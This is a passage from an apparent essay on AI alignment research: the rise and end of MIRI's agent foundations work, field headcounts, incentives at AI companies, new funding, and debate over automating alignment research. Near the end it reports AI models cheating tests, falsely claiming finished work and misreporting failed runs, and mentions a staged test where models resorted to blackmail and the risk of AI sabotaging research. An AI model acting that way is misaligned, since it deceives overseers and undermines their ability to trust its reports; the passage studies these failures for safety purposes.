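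Soares expected deconfusion to be serial, meaning that researchers cannot clear up some confusions until they have cleared up others. Cauchy, for instance, relied on earlier methods of approximation. This dependence is a reason to start early, because hiring more people later cannot make up for all the lost time. But it also makes a deadline harder to meet, whatever the budget. Soares hoped the new projects would partly avoid this problem, because excellent engineers from many backgrounds could contribute to them, while agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician.

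He concluded from history that small communities often clear up such confusions, and that their ideas spread quickly once they are coherent. He therefore wanted MIRI to work on the problem and leave persuasion to others. His example was Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which lets a 14-year-old skip confusions that serious thinkers had about AI risk in 1998. But the historical evidence suffers from a selection effect, because small groups that achieve nothing seldom appear in histories of science.

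Soares complained that AI had no venue where researchers could report that they had become a little less confused about something. Such insights usually sound obvious once stated, so they do not look like impressive results. He admitted that his own academic papers did a poor job of explaining what had confused him. A new journal might not have solved this, since *Cortex* received few suitable papers for its exploratory format.

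Yudkowsky made the case by analogy in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, which imagines people trying to reach the Moon before anyone has discovered calculus or Newton's laws. Better engines would not be enough, because nobody would know where to point the rocket. The analogy shows how a theory can be essential long before it has a use. But it assumes that intelligence has something like Newton's laws and that designers need to know them. It also leaves open how deep the foundations must go, since Clairaut predicted the return of Halley's comet using calculus that nobody could yet justify.

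### Faraday, Maxwell and unpublished research

Soares's main historical example was electromagnetism. In his account, Michael Faraday had mostly correct intuitions but could convey them only through hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into three lines.

This supports Soares's claim that one person's intuitions can become a theory that anyone can learn, but it also shows how long that can take. Faraday discovered in 1831 that a changing magnetic field produces a current, Maxwell published his full theory in 1865, and Heaviside still had to condense the equations after that. Faraday could also test his intuitions with magnets and coils, whereas MIRI's theorists had no experiment to test whether they had understood agency correctly.

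MIRI used the same example to defend its 2018 decision to keep most new research private unless it had a specific reason to publish. Soares argued that half-formed ideas would be of little use to others, just as most scientists could ignore Faraday's journals and wait for Maxwell's equations. But Faraday published his research at length, and Maxwell, who was forty years younger, drew on it to build his theory. If Faraday had kept it private, Maxwell would have had much less to work from.

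The main reason for secrecy was that a better understanding of intelligence might help people build dangerous AI sooner. Soares argued that an insight like interval arithmetic would be safe to publish, because it keeps track of rounding errors in a calculation but does not make computers faster. He contrasted it with probability theory, which was central to the development of machine learning, though nobody could have foreseen this. MIRI's researchers had noticed that they avoided promising ideas for fear of such consequences, and that they thought more freely when they knew their ideas would be kept private.

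Soares expected the policy to make it substantially harder to recruit people, attract donors and get useful criticism from outside. The physicists who wrote for *Epistemological Letters* had instead shared their work, and Herbert's error led to the no-cloning theorem only because other people saw it.

### From research to policy

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the search for new foundations had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They gave it up partly because progress was too slow, given how soon Soares thought advanced AI might arrive.

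MIRI did not run out of money. It spent $1.65 million in 2015 and just over $7.4 million in 2020, when Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million.

The announcement concerned the projects from 2017, and work on agent foundations continued. MIRI kept most of its other research private too, but its researchers published two new frameworks in 2020. Scott Garrabrant's "Cartesian frames" describes agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. "Infra-Bayesianism", by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel, deals with reasoners whose hypotheses may not include the truth.

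In early 2024, MIRI's Harlan Stewart reported that the institute's new top priority was public communication and policy. Its leaders had become more pessimistic about anyone solving alignment in time, and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the development of the most advanced AI. That June, MIRI (2024) announced that the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, doubted that such work would produce significant results soon enough. The leadership considered refocusing the team or sponsoring it as an independent group, but decided against both.

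The researchers were then in much the same position as academics whose grants had ended. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), Abram Demski wrote that he had been out of a job for over a month and had not yet found funding. The discussions leading to the decision, and then grant applications, had taken up much of his research time that year.

### Four standards of success

Whether the programme failed depends on what it had to achieve, and its supporters disagreed about that. In *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, Rice and Manheim (2022) found four arguments for the part of agent foundations that concerns how reliable agents should reason and decide. They noted that supporters often used more than one, or left it unclear which they meant.

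| Argument | What the research has to do |
|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Improve understanding of some topics that matter for safety |
| Deconfusion | Make researchers less confused about agency, which they must be before they can align advanced AI |
| Precise specification | Produce a theory exact enough to build at least one safe advanced system |
| Prediction | Produce a theory exact enough to predict how any advanced system will behave |

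The argument from incidental utility is the easiest to defend, but it gives no reason to prefer this research to any other. The other three imply that nobody can align advanced AI without this research. Precise specification requires a theory of only one system, and its designers can build that system to fit the theory. Prediction requires a theory that also covers systems whose inner workings are largely unknown, such as today's neural networks.

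MIRI's own researchers gave different answers. Demski expected that people would eventually be able to build agents "from the ground up", which is the hope behind precise specification. Soares said the research aimed to give future developers a clear view of the problem, and that solutions to these problems would not directly tell anyone how to build a safe system. By Soares's standard, the research could succeed without producing a final theory.

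Logical induction is enough to meet the lowest standard. Nobody has produced a theory that meets either of the two highest. Deconfusion is harder to assess, because it depends on how clearly people think now compared with how clearly they would have thought otherwise.

### Why the programme ended

MIRI's leaders mentioned lack of time in both 2020 and 2024. Lack of time is hard to separate from a wrong choice of approach, because research that would succeed in 2070 is a bad choice for someone who expects advanced AI in 2030 but may be a very good one for someone who expects it in 2100. Ten years was unlikely to be enough if deconfusion is as serial as Soares believed and electromagnetism is a fair guide to its speed.

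The evidence against one part of the approach is better. MIRI tried to find new foundations for AI that could replace gradient descent, and failed. Dewey and the other advisers had doubted from the beginning that MIRI's formal theories would apply to systems like neural networks, and so far developers have not applied them to such systems. But this does not show that people can make advanced AI safe without understanding it, and Soares and Yudkowsky did not conclude that. In 2020 they were as pessimistic as before about most other approaches to alignment.

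Secrecy may have made matters worse. The unpublished projects appear to have produced less work of lasting use than the agent foundations research that MIRI published, which outsiders could read and criticise. An employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* said a research push in 2020 and 2021 was the right bet but resulted in essentially nothing. But the private projects were also more ambitious, so they might have failed even if MIRI had published them. The clearest harm from secrecy is that outsiders cannot examine the work to find out which of Soares's three possible explanations is correct, and another group could repeat the same mistakes.

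Outsiders may also have undervalued what MIRI achieved. The same employee called the agent foundations team "a slam dunk at the time", because many of its ideas became basic to how people discuss agency in AI. Open Philanthropy, though critical of MIRI, credited it with describing in depth the problem of giving AI the right values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was interested. Clearer concepts like these can spread without anyone citing their source. But MIRI did much of this early work before it had a full-time research programme, and on a much smaller budget, so little can be inferred from it about the value of the larger programme.

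The most likely explanation is that the work was too slow for the deadline its leaders believed in, and that much of it concerned idealised reasoners too unlike the systems companies were building. Freedom from teaching and academic promotion solved neither problem. A small team was probably still worth funding, given Dewey's 10% and how few others did such work, but there is little sign that the much larger budget after 2017 produced proportionally more understanding. MIRI now campaigns for a long halt to frontier AI development, which would also give foundational research more time.

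## AI alignment: how a young field divides its effort

MIRI's agent foundations team was the largest group of its kind when it closed in 2024. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), Stephen McAleese listed 67 active technical AI safety organisations and estimated that they had the equivalent of 604 full-time staff. He classified only three as agent foundations groups: Dovetail Research with five people, CORAL with two and Orthogonal with one. Their eight people made up 1.3% of the total and were fewer than the ten on MIRI's team.

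### Counting the researchers

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model, and evaluations test what a model can and will do.

| Type of work | Full-time staff | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed or hard to classify | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
| Everything else | 102 | 17% |

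These are rough guesses from staff pages, LinkedIn and publications. McAleese also gave each organisation a single label, so all 40 people he counted at Anthropic are under interpretability and all 50 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) are under evaluations, although AISI has a small team that works on mathematical guarantees. Some theorists are under other headings. The Alignment Research Center has four people in a category of its own, and Timaeus, which uses algebraic geometry to study how networks learn, has eight under interpretability. Counting both as foundational would raise the share to 3.3%.

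The list also includes only a few people who work alone, and it leaves out university researchers who don't describe their work as AI safety. Abram Demski lost his job when MIRI's team closed but carried on with the same research, so the fall from 18 people to eight partly reflects a change in who has an employer. One reader noticed that McAleese's revisions had always raised his figures for earlier years, and suggested that the current total might be too low by 50% to 100%. Even if McAleese had overlooked 30 agent foundations researchers and nobody else, agent foundations researchers would still make up only 6% of the field.

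Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) divides the field by research agenda instead of by organisation. It estimates that more than 500 people "in some sense" work on improving models' behaviour by adjusting them during training. It gives no figure for agent foundations, one of its nine theoretical agendas. Its estimates for the other eight add up to between 14 and 73 people, and some names appear under several agendas. The *Theory* page on the Shallow Review website lists 65 papers and posts across the nine agendas, out of about 800 links in the whole review.

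The reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and they admit that they mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that one can already write a paper about. A survey like this can therefore miss foundational work for the same reason a hiring committee might. Even so, all kinds of theory together probably make up less than a tenth of the field.

### Alice, Bob and Carol

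John Wentworth, who works on a mathematical theory of concepts, tried to explain this pattern in *The Field of AI Alignment*, a forum post from December 2024. He thought most alignment researchers were working on problems that were easy to study instead of the ones that mattered most. He didn't argue for that claim in the post, but linked to earlier writing and focused on how the field had got there.

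His explanation is mostly a selection effect. Two hypothetical researchers, Alice and Bob, are new to the field, and each has a few months of funding. Alice works on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows even when somebody has tampered with the sensors people rely on. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, correctly concludes that she is making no progress, and moves to policy work. Bob has some small results, so he stays and funders keep paying him.

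A hypothetical example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose 100 newcomers split evenly between hard and easy problems, and each year 30% of those on hard problems and 80% of those on easy ones produce enough results for a renewal. About 12% of those who remain after two years are working on hard problems, and about 2% after four. As Wentworth says, this shift would happen even if the easy problems were the right ones to work on.

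He then applied the same idea to companies. An imaginary chief executive called Sam wants to build advanced AI before anyone else and also needs a safety strategy. He consults two clever advisers. Eliezer thinks alignment is so hard that racing is out of the question, while Paul's view can just about be stretched to allow it. Sam adopts a version of Paul's view, and it becomes friendlier to racing as it spreads through the company. (The names are those of Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who used to work there.)

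Wentworth's last character is Carol, who also studies latent knowledge. She notices that tampered sensors would remove the feedback she needs to improve a design, and briefly wonders whether she could do without it. She can't see where to begin, so she flinches and goes back to something easier. Afterwards she justifies this, for example by saying that the easier version is a useful first step.

The selection story is the most convincing of the three because it assumes so little. Junior researchers who replied to the post described being under this pressure. One had burned out, and another had kept producing papers for longer than seemed sensible because short grants required visible progress. The flinch explanation is harder to assess because Wentworth admits he is speculating about what goes on in other people's heads, and anyone who defends their choice of problem can be accused of rationalising.

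He proposed recruiting people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a community mostly separate from the existing field. He blamed the shortage of such people on recruitment through student clubs. That explanation seems out of date or wrong. At MATS, a large training programme that pairs newcomers with established researchers, only about a fifth of recent participants were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals.

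### Is it wrong to prefer soluble problems?

In later reviews of the post, one reader gave it +4 points for its account of streetlighting and flinching, while another gave it −4 and argued that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible prioritisation.

That objection is serious. Wentworth himself says Alice had no way forward, and if she was right about that, she was also right to leave. Likewise, mathematicians in the 1730s could not have made calculus rigorous through courage alone.

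Theorists also disagree about which problems are the hard ones, and Christiano once published a list of 27 disagreements with Yudkowsky. A researcher who refuses to work on anything easier may therefore spend ten years on a problem that turns out not to matter, or on an approach that was never going to work. Many of leading alignment researchers' 2018 research programmes have made little progress since. Persistence can waste as much effort as streetlighting, but the waste is harder to see because persisting at an important-sounding problem looks admirable.

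Debate is also an awkward choice as the easy problem. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* examines when protocols for supervising a more capable system lead the participants to behave well, when such protocols are provably impossible, and how large their errors can be. Debate is one of the protocols it covers. These are foundational questions, and people reached them through a topic that Wentworth considered tractable but irrelevant.

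Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, replied instead that most work in most fields is poor, partly because of bad incentives, but a few people do good work anyway. He thought it was asking a lot to expect alignment to be different. In his view, research on making AI more capable followed the same pattern. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone at first noticed an important OpenAI paper on the power laws that describe how models improve as they get larger, but the field still advanced very quickly.

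This is a good answer to a complaint about average quality, but it works less well against the selection story. A field can tolerate any amount of weak work as long as the few people working on the important problems can continue, but Alice couldn't. The researchers who built large language models had employers willing to spend heavily on them, even when academics were unimpressed.

Other critics, contrary to Wentworth, think the field's big mistake was to wait so long before experimenting on real neural networks, while theorists reasoned about agents with unlimited computing power. Theorists can fairly answer that mathematicians use infinite limits all the time. For example, the theorem that a neural network can approximate almost any function puts no limit on the network's size. But the critics have a stronger argument about feedback, because someone who reasons for years without an experiment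 or a proof to check against may be going wrong without knowing it.

### Theorists who don't want to choose

Wentworth praised the people at ILIAD, a conference on alignment theory, for seeing ways into the hard problems. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who helped organise it, agrees with Wentworth that mathematical work on alignment is neglected and perhaps crucial. But he objected to Wentworth's dismissal of everybody else's work, which he thought was unfair and would make it harder to win support for theory. If theory succeeds, he expects it will be because theorists engage with ordinary work on real systems.

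He made a similar argument in a published conversation with Nora Ammann and Matt MacDermott about how to strengthen agent foundations. He wanted recruits who believe that alignment needs conceptual progress and who also accept that large language models are here to stay. Ammann wanted closer contact with interpretability and evaluations. MacDermott thought a useful theory of agency might be within reach, mainly because people had spent so little time looking for one. He suggested sending junior people who know the alignment literature to assist senior academics in fields such as information theory, who could then see whether their methods apply.

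Foundational work can also be rewarded too much, at least in some places. Much of the conceptual writing on alignment appears on online forums, which have no equivalent of the standards of machine-learning conferences. Some researchers worry that people gain status there by coining terms, announcing new directions, or using mathematics that impresses readers without supporting a useful claim. Insiders' approval matters a lot, and a philosophical insight can spread widely without evidence. Wentworth's post had received 328 points, and the reviewer who disliked it guessed that readers had rewarded it for being provocative.

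Conceptual work in AI alignment can get too much attention and too little financial support, because the two come from different people. A bold conceptual post may get more readers on a forum than it deserves, yet give its author nothing that a grant committee or employer would count. Forum readers also reward proposing a foundation more than the slow work of finding out whether it holds.

### What people concluded from MIRI's retreat

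One theorist MIRI used to support thinks Wentworth left out an important cause. When MIRI gave up, many people concluded that no approach like agent foundations could work. Its pessimism also put people off because anyone who thought MIRI might be right could decide that the situation would then be hopeless, so they might as well assume MIRI was wrong.

If people concluded that, they read too much into it, because MIRI's leaders stopped mainly for lack of time. Language models were also improving rapidly in those years and gave researchers real systems to experiment on for the first time, which would have drawn people away from pure theory whatever MIRI did. Nobody has separated the effect of better language models from the effect of MIRI stopping.

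### Working for the companies

The number of alignment researchers at the companies that build the most advanced models depends on who is counted. McAleese estimated 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and five at Meta. Together these 90 people make up 15% of his total. Bloomberg columnist Olson's estimate in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026) was much higher. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 people working full-time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including around 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

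If Olson's figure were used instead of McAleese's, the companies would employ about 42% of the field. But Olson probably included many people who build filters and monitor misuse, and McAleese's definition of alignment researchers excludes them. The companies' share of the research is therefore uncertain, but large enough for their preferences to matter. Safety is a small part of what the companies do. The 373 people are about 3.4% of more than 11,000 staff, and Arb Research estimated that safety teams made up less than 5% of staff at each of five companies, and less than 1% at one of them.

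Some kinds of safety research help a company more than others. Methods that make a model follow instructions also make it a better product. Evaluations provide material for the documents that companies publish with each new model, and help companies comply with European rules and a Californian law. They can also serve a political purpose. In one Anthropic test, models resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario. A member of Anthropic's alignment-science team said the point of the test was "to have something to describe to policymakers" (quoted in Willison, 2026). That may well be a good use of an experiment, but it favours results that are vivid and quick to explain.

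A clearer account of what a goal is would give a company little to sell, and its competitors could use it for free. It might also give the company a reason to delay a product. Arrow's argument about firms applies here almost unchanged, whereas in most of the other fields it had to be adapted to researchers on public salaries.

Companies don't dictate every choice, however. Arb Research quotes Altman saying of researchers, "they're going to work on what they're going to work on". Anthropic has supported ambitious interpretability research for years. But a company can end a line of work at any time. In February, Tech Brew (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had dissolved its seven-person "mission alignment" team less than two years after creating it. Arb Research found no public alignment agenda at OpenAI and no named successor to its earlier Superalignment team.

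### Ngo's history of the pragmatic turn

Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind from 2018 and at OpenAI from 2021. In his 2026 essay *What just happened?*, he argues that alignment researchers did a great deal to make AI more capable, and that the term "alignment research" has lost most of its meaning as a result.

Ngo begins with Christiano, who argued in the 2010s that people might build advanced AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. If so, alignment researchers should work on systems like the ones that already existed. Ngo thinks Christiano's forecast was right. But he also thinks it led people to treat understanding intelligence as useful only for building a different kind of AI from scratch, as MIRI had hoped to do, and to overlook that it might help align neural networks. That possibility is why he is now enthusiastic about agent foundations.

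The main product of the new approach was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI meant this as a first step towards supervising systems more capable than people. In the company's own tests, people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than 100 times its size. OpenAI used the technique in ChatGPT, whose success brought many billions of dollars into AI.

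Ngo tells similar stories about the other two leading companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had come from OpenAI's safety work, helped start DeepMind's first large language model and then led a project that added RLHF. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, later said, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper presented a general-purpose assistant as a laboratory for studying alignment. Ngo objects that no such assistant existed, so the researchers were inventing the thing they proposed to align.

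Each step had a safety justification, such as that more capable models would allow better safety research, or that using up the easy improvements now would prevent a sudden jump later. Ngo thinks arguments about what would otherwise have happened are so flexible that people can nearly always find one for what they already want to do, especially when it brings money and prestige. He includes himself, and says such attractions were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He doesn't claim that every such argument was bad.

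Christiano has defended the work on RLHF. He thinks ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if its developers had trained it only to imitate good conversations. Ngo doubts this, citing OpenAI's test results and the erratic behavior of an early Microsoft chatbot without RLHF. His evidence suggests that RLHF made the product better, but it can't show how long the industry would have taken to find a working alternative.

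Ngo wrote the essay after turning against his former employers, and much of it is about other people's motives. His account of which parts of the research programme the companies kept is easier to check. RLHF was immediately useful to all three companies, and they developed it quickly. The more ambitious supervision methods it was supposed to lead to have developed more slowly. Ngo writes that "to a first approximation, this next thing never came", which is a little harsh, since researchers at DeepMind and elsewhere published new theoretical work on debate in 2025. But the part of the programme that improved a product still advanced much faster than the part that needed new concepts, as Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict.

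### New money for theory

AISI, where Irving is now chief scientist, runs the largest recent attempt to shift the balance, the Alignment Project, which launched in July 2025 with a fund of over £15 million. The institute wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it had deliberately chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated. A central aim was to recruit theorists. Irving's announcement to mathematicians, *UK AI Security Institute Alignment Conference* (2025), asked for experts in complexity theory, learning dynamics and other theoretical areas, including people who had never worked on AI safety. The institute invited some of them to a three-day conference in London that October.

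AISI's case for this work is close to Soares's case for deconfusion. AISI notes that information theory became far more tractable once people had the concept of entropy, an exact measure of uncertainty, and suspects that putting a few intuitive ideas about AI security into mathematics could have a similar effect.

UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* announced the results in February 2026. The institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. New partners had raised total funding to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put Open Philanthropy's spending on technical alignment and oversight projects at around $12 million in the year before the launch.

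AISI did not say in its announcement how many of the 60 projects are theoretical, and the examples it gave are mixed. Economists at Yale and MIT will apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI systems. Two researchers at Stanford will test a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which might make its results easier to predict. The non-profit LawZero will lead a project to design an AI system that proposes and checks hypotheses without pursuing goals of its own. Another grant, which is plainly empirical, pays for five people at the ELLIS Institute in Tübingen to spend two years studying whether models can detect when someone is testing them.

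Even a modest share of this money would matter to such a small field. If a quarter of it went to theory, and a theorist costs £100,000 a year, it would pay for about 34 people for two years. That is over four times as many as McAleese found in agent foundations.

They would not all be doing agent foundations, though. Two of the project's advisers, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise it for seeking provable guarantees. A proof gives theorists the feedback that critics say conceptual work lacks, and gives funders something to judge. But someone has to decide what the guarantee should cover before anyone can prove it, and a good definition of an agent or a goal may not come with a theorem. Reviewers who want proofs could be as unimpressed by such work as Open Philanthropy's reviewers were by most of MIRI's.

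The fund is not independent of the companies either. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft are also partners. It is also unclear how long the money will last. In February, AISI said that applications for a second round would open in the summer. By August, it wrote in *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026, although it expected to run other academic grants. Given this uncertainty, a mathematician who has just moved into the field may reasonably hesitate to start on a problem that could take ten years.

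The evidence that incentives favour other work is fairly good. Companies gain more from that work, short grants encourage it, and people on both sides of the argument describe the pressure to do it. Whether more agent foundations research would be worth having is less certain, given MIRI's results, but finding out would take few people. Doubling the eight people in McAleese's count would take just over 1% of the field's other technical staff. If even a few of those staff are adding little where they are, the field would lose almost nothing by moving them.

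This research may lack people as well as money. Arb Research lists four funders for Vanessa Kosoy's mathematical theory of agents, including AISI and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), and estimates that three people work on it. The grants may be small, but there may also be few people both able and willing to do the work. In that case, MacDermott's plan to interest established academics could achieve more than a larger fund for those already in the field.

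## Conceptual research under a deadline: the proposal to automate it

Training more people to do agent foundations research would take years. Many alignment researchers doubt there is enough time, because they expect AI systems more capable than people to arrive soon. Some therefore hope AI systems can do the conceptual work.

### How a deadline changes the sum

In the invented example from the start, the foundational project has a 10% chance of a result worth 400 after ten years, and the applied project yields 2 a year. Suppose there is some chance each year that powerful AI arrives, after which neither project produces anything of value.

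| Yearly chance that powerful AI arrives | Value of foundational project | Value of applied project | What the foundational result must be worth to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24.6 | 15.4 | 252 |
| 10% | 8.6 | 9.4 | 441 |
| 30% | 0.7 | 3.9 | 2,267 |

The applied project becomes the better choice once the yearly chance exceeds about 8.5%. Someone who expects powerful AI within a few years therefore has good reason to prefer experiments on today's systems. MIRI's leaders reasoned similarly when they closed their agent foundations team.

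The deadline can also support the opposite choice. If nobody could undo a mistake with powerful AI, a theory that prevented the mistake might be worth far more than 400. At a yearly chance of 10%, the theory has to be worth only a tenth more than that to break even, but at 30% it has to be worth more than five times as much. If the work is as serial as Soares believes, anyone who thinks the theory is essential should begin at once. But the work is wasted if it is certain to finish too late, however valuable the theory is.

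Much therefore depends on how long conceptual work takes, and AI might shorten it.

### Carlsmith's plan

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) worried that companies would use AI to speed up AI development while safety research still depended on slow, scarce humans. He wanted developers to aim first for systems that safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He expected this to be much easier than making a superintelligence safe, and very helpful for doing so later.

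The main difficulty he discussed is evaluation. If people can tell good research from bad, developers can train a system on those judgements, or keep adjusting it until its work improves. If they can't, the system may learn to flatter their biases or to cheat, or people may not know what to make of its work.

People can judge research by experiment, by formal proof or by argument. Experiments give the clearest signal when they produce a single number, such as a model's error rate. Even when the results need interpretation, as in biology, researchers can make new predictions and test them. Mathematicians have also been fairly good at checking proofs, even without computers. But in philosophy, or in forecasting the distant future, people have to decide by thinking and arguing, without seeing the answer. Carlsmith thinks people's record in these areas is much weaker, because disagreements persist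 and are hard to resolve.

He uses "conceptual research" to mean work that people can judge only by argument. In alignment, it includes theories of agency, accounts of how AI might become dangerous, and overall strategies. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance but does not count, because physicists could test its predictions.

Carlsmith proposed automating empirical alignment research first, then using a huge amount of it to find out how far people can trust AI on conceptual questions. For example, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI assistance helps people who missed them to spot them. They could keep recent results in string theory out of a system's training, then see whether physicists from other specialties can use the system to reproduce them. They could also train a system on easy problems and test it on harder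 ones that people can still check, which would give some idea of how it would do on problems that nobody can check.

Carlsmith argued that developers could automate conceptual research without first doing a lot of it, just as they could build an AI system that does physics without doing much physics themselves. The plan starts with what is easy to check, as in the streetlight effect, but the early experiments are meant to help researchers reach the harder questions. He admitted that even the first stage might require major conceptual advances, and that AI systems might sabotage the research. He also thought that slowing AI development would remain extremely important, because rushing this work during rapid AI progress would be very dangerous.

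### What experiments take for granted

One reply to Carlsmith pointed out that ordinary experiments already depend on conceptual work. The writer had wanted to know how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain neurotransmitters, the chemicals they use to signal to one another. Some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. The writer thought the shorter figure came from measuring how quickly the chemical leaves the gap between two cells and assuming that it leaves by reabsorption. If most of it drifts away instead, the experiment did not measure reabsorption time.

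A researcher who trusted only experiments could repeat both measurements, get the same two numbers, and conclude that biology is messy. Finding the error requires asking whether the experiment measures what people think it measures. Psychologists studying ego depletion were slow to ask this about their own tasks.

Carlsmith answered that his definition concerns how people judge an idea, not the kind of thinking that produced it. Once someone suggests that the chemical drifts away, biologists can test the suggestion. He agreed that normal science needs a lot of conceptual thinking, and found this encouraging because companies that want AI to do biology will have to make it good at such thinking, and alignment researchers can then use that AI too.

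The critic replied that people can't check what an AI system leaves out. A reader can usually confirm a report that a paper lacks a key idea, but has no similar way to confirm a report that nothing is missing. Another participant proposed lower standards, such as requiring only that the system not miss much more than human researchers do. The critic thought developers would still have to hope the system met them, because heavy training often teaches systems to exploit flaws in whatever measure developers use.

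Carlsmith pointed out that the same problem arises when developers ask AI for a better network design, and he saw no reason why omissions should be more common in alignment. He seems right about how often they happen, but a company that overlooks a better design can look again later, which may not be possible after an omission in alignment.

Another commenter suggested a reason bad ideas last longer in philosophy than in science. Scientists who reach the right answer early can keep collecting evidence until the doubters give in, as supporters of plate tectonics did. Philosophers have no such way to settle a dispute, so people with bad ideas can rise in the profession and hire others like themselves. This is another selection effect, and automation could strengthen it if developers train AI on the judgements of whoever has the most influence.

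### When nobody can safely try again

Automated alignment research also has to keep pace with automated research on making AI more capable. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Griffin (2026) argues that alignment research may fall behind because researchers cannot safely run the most informative test, which would be to deploy a misaligned superintelligence, watch the catastrophe and then correct the system.

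Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, develop this into an objection to plans like Carlsmith's. The four researchers, who include Irving, work at the UK AI Security Institute. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous system is safe even if no AI is trying to deceive them. Somebody has to judge how much a test of honesty, or other indirect evidence, reveals about behaviour in situations too dangerous to try, and to combine many results that may share the same mistaken assumption.

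Tests that share an assumption can all fail together. Suppose each of five tests has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Now suppose all five rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and they all miss the system if it is wrong. Each test can still have a 20% chance of missing the system, but the chance that all five do is now about 10%, more than 300 times as high. Adding more tests that rely on the same assumption would hardly reduce it.

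Human researchers make such mistakes too. But Bowkis and colleagues expect errors in AI research to be harder to spot, partly because developers train AI systems to produce work that people approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones people miss. Systems with the same training will also tend to make the same mistakes. Current systems already misreport their work. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. People can catch many such errors now, but this may get harder as the work becomes more complex.

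Bowkis and colleagues do not reject automation, but they think developers first need to learn how to train systems for tasks that people judge badly. Carlsmith wants the early empirical work to achieve the same thing. Their objection most weakens the idea that this early work is easy to check, because even an automated search for bad behaviour depends on someone's judgement about which behaviour to look for and how to interpret it.

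### What AI could and could not do by late 2026

AI systems made major progress in mathematics in 2026. In September, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Live Science reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, but the company denies having seen it. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by its model Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. Proof-checking programs accepted a formal version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems.

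A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from the stated definitions and assumptions. In both cases, mathematicians had already stated the question precisely, whereas Cantor's great contribution was the definition itself. The distinction is not absolute. A hard proof may require new concepts, and a successful proof is evidence that those concepts are useful. But that kind of success can still be checked by formal proof, so it does not show how well AI does on questions that only argument can settle.

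AI also helps with empirical work that has a clear numerical goal. METR, which tests AI capabilities, ran a pilot experiment in which people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using one of two randomly assigned models (*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task*, 2026). Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight with Opus 4.6.

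Models did worse on less clearly defined work. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested six models on 11 realistic tasks drawn from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the best two models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks requiring judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. As in the neurotransmitter example, the experiment did not measure what the researcher thought it measured.

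*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a November round in which six models again failed to reach the employee standard on any task. On research tasks, they reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. Still, the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 82%, compared with 65% for Fable 5.1 in October. If the two rounds are comparable, models are quickly approaching the employee standard.

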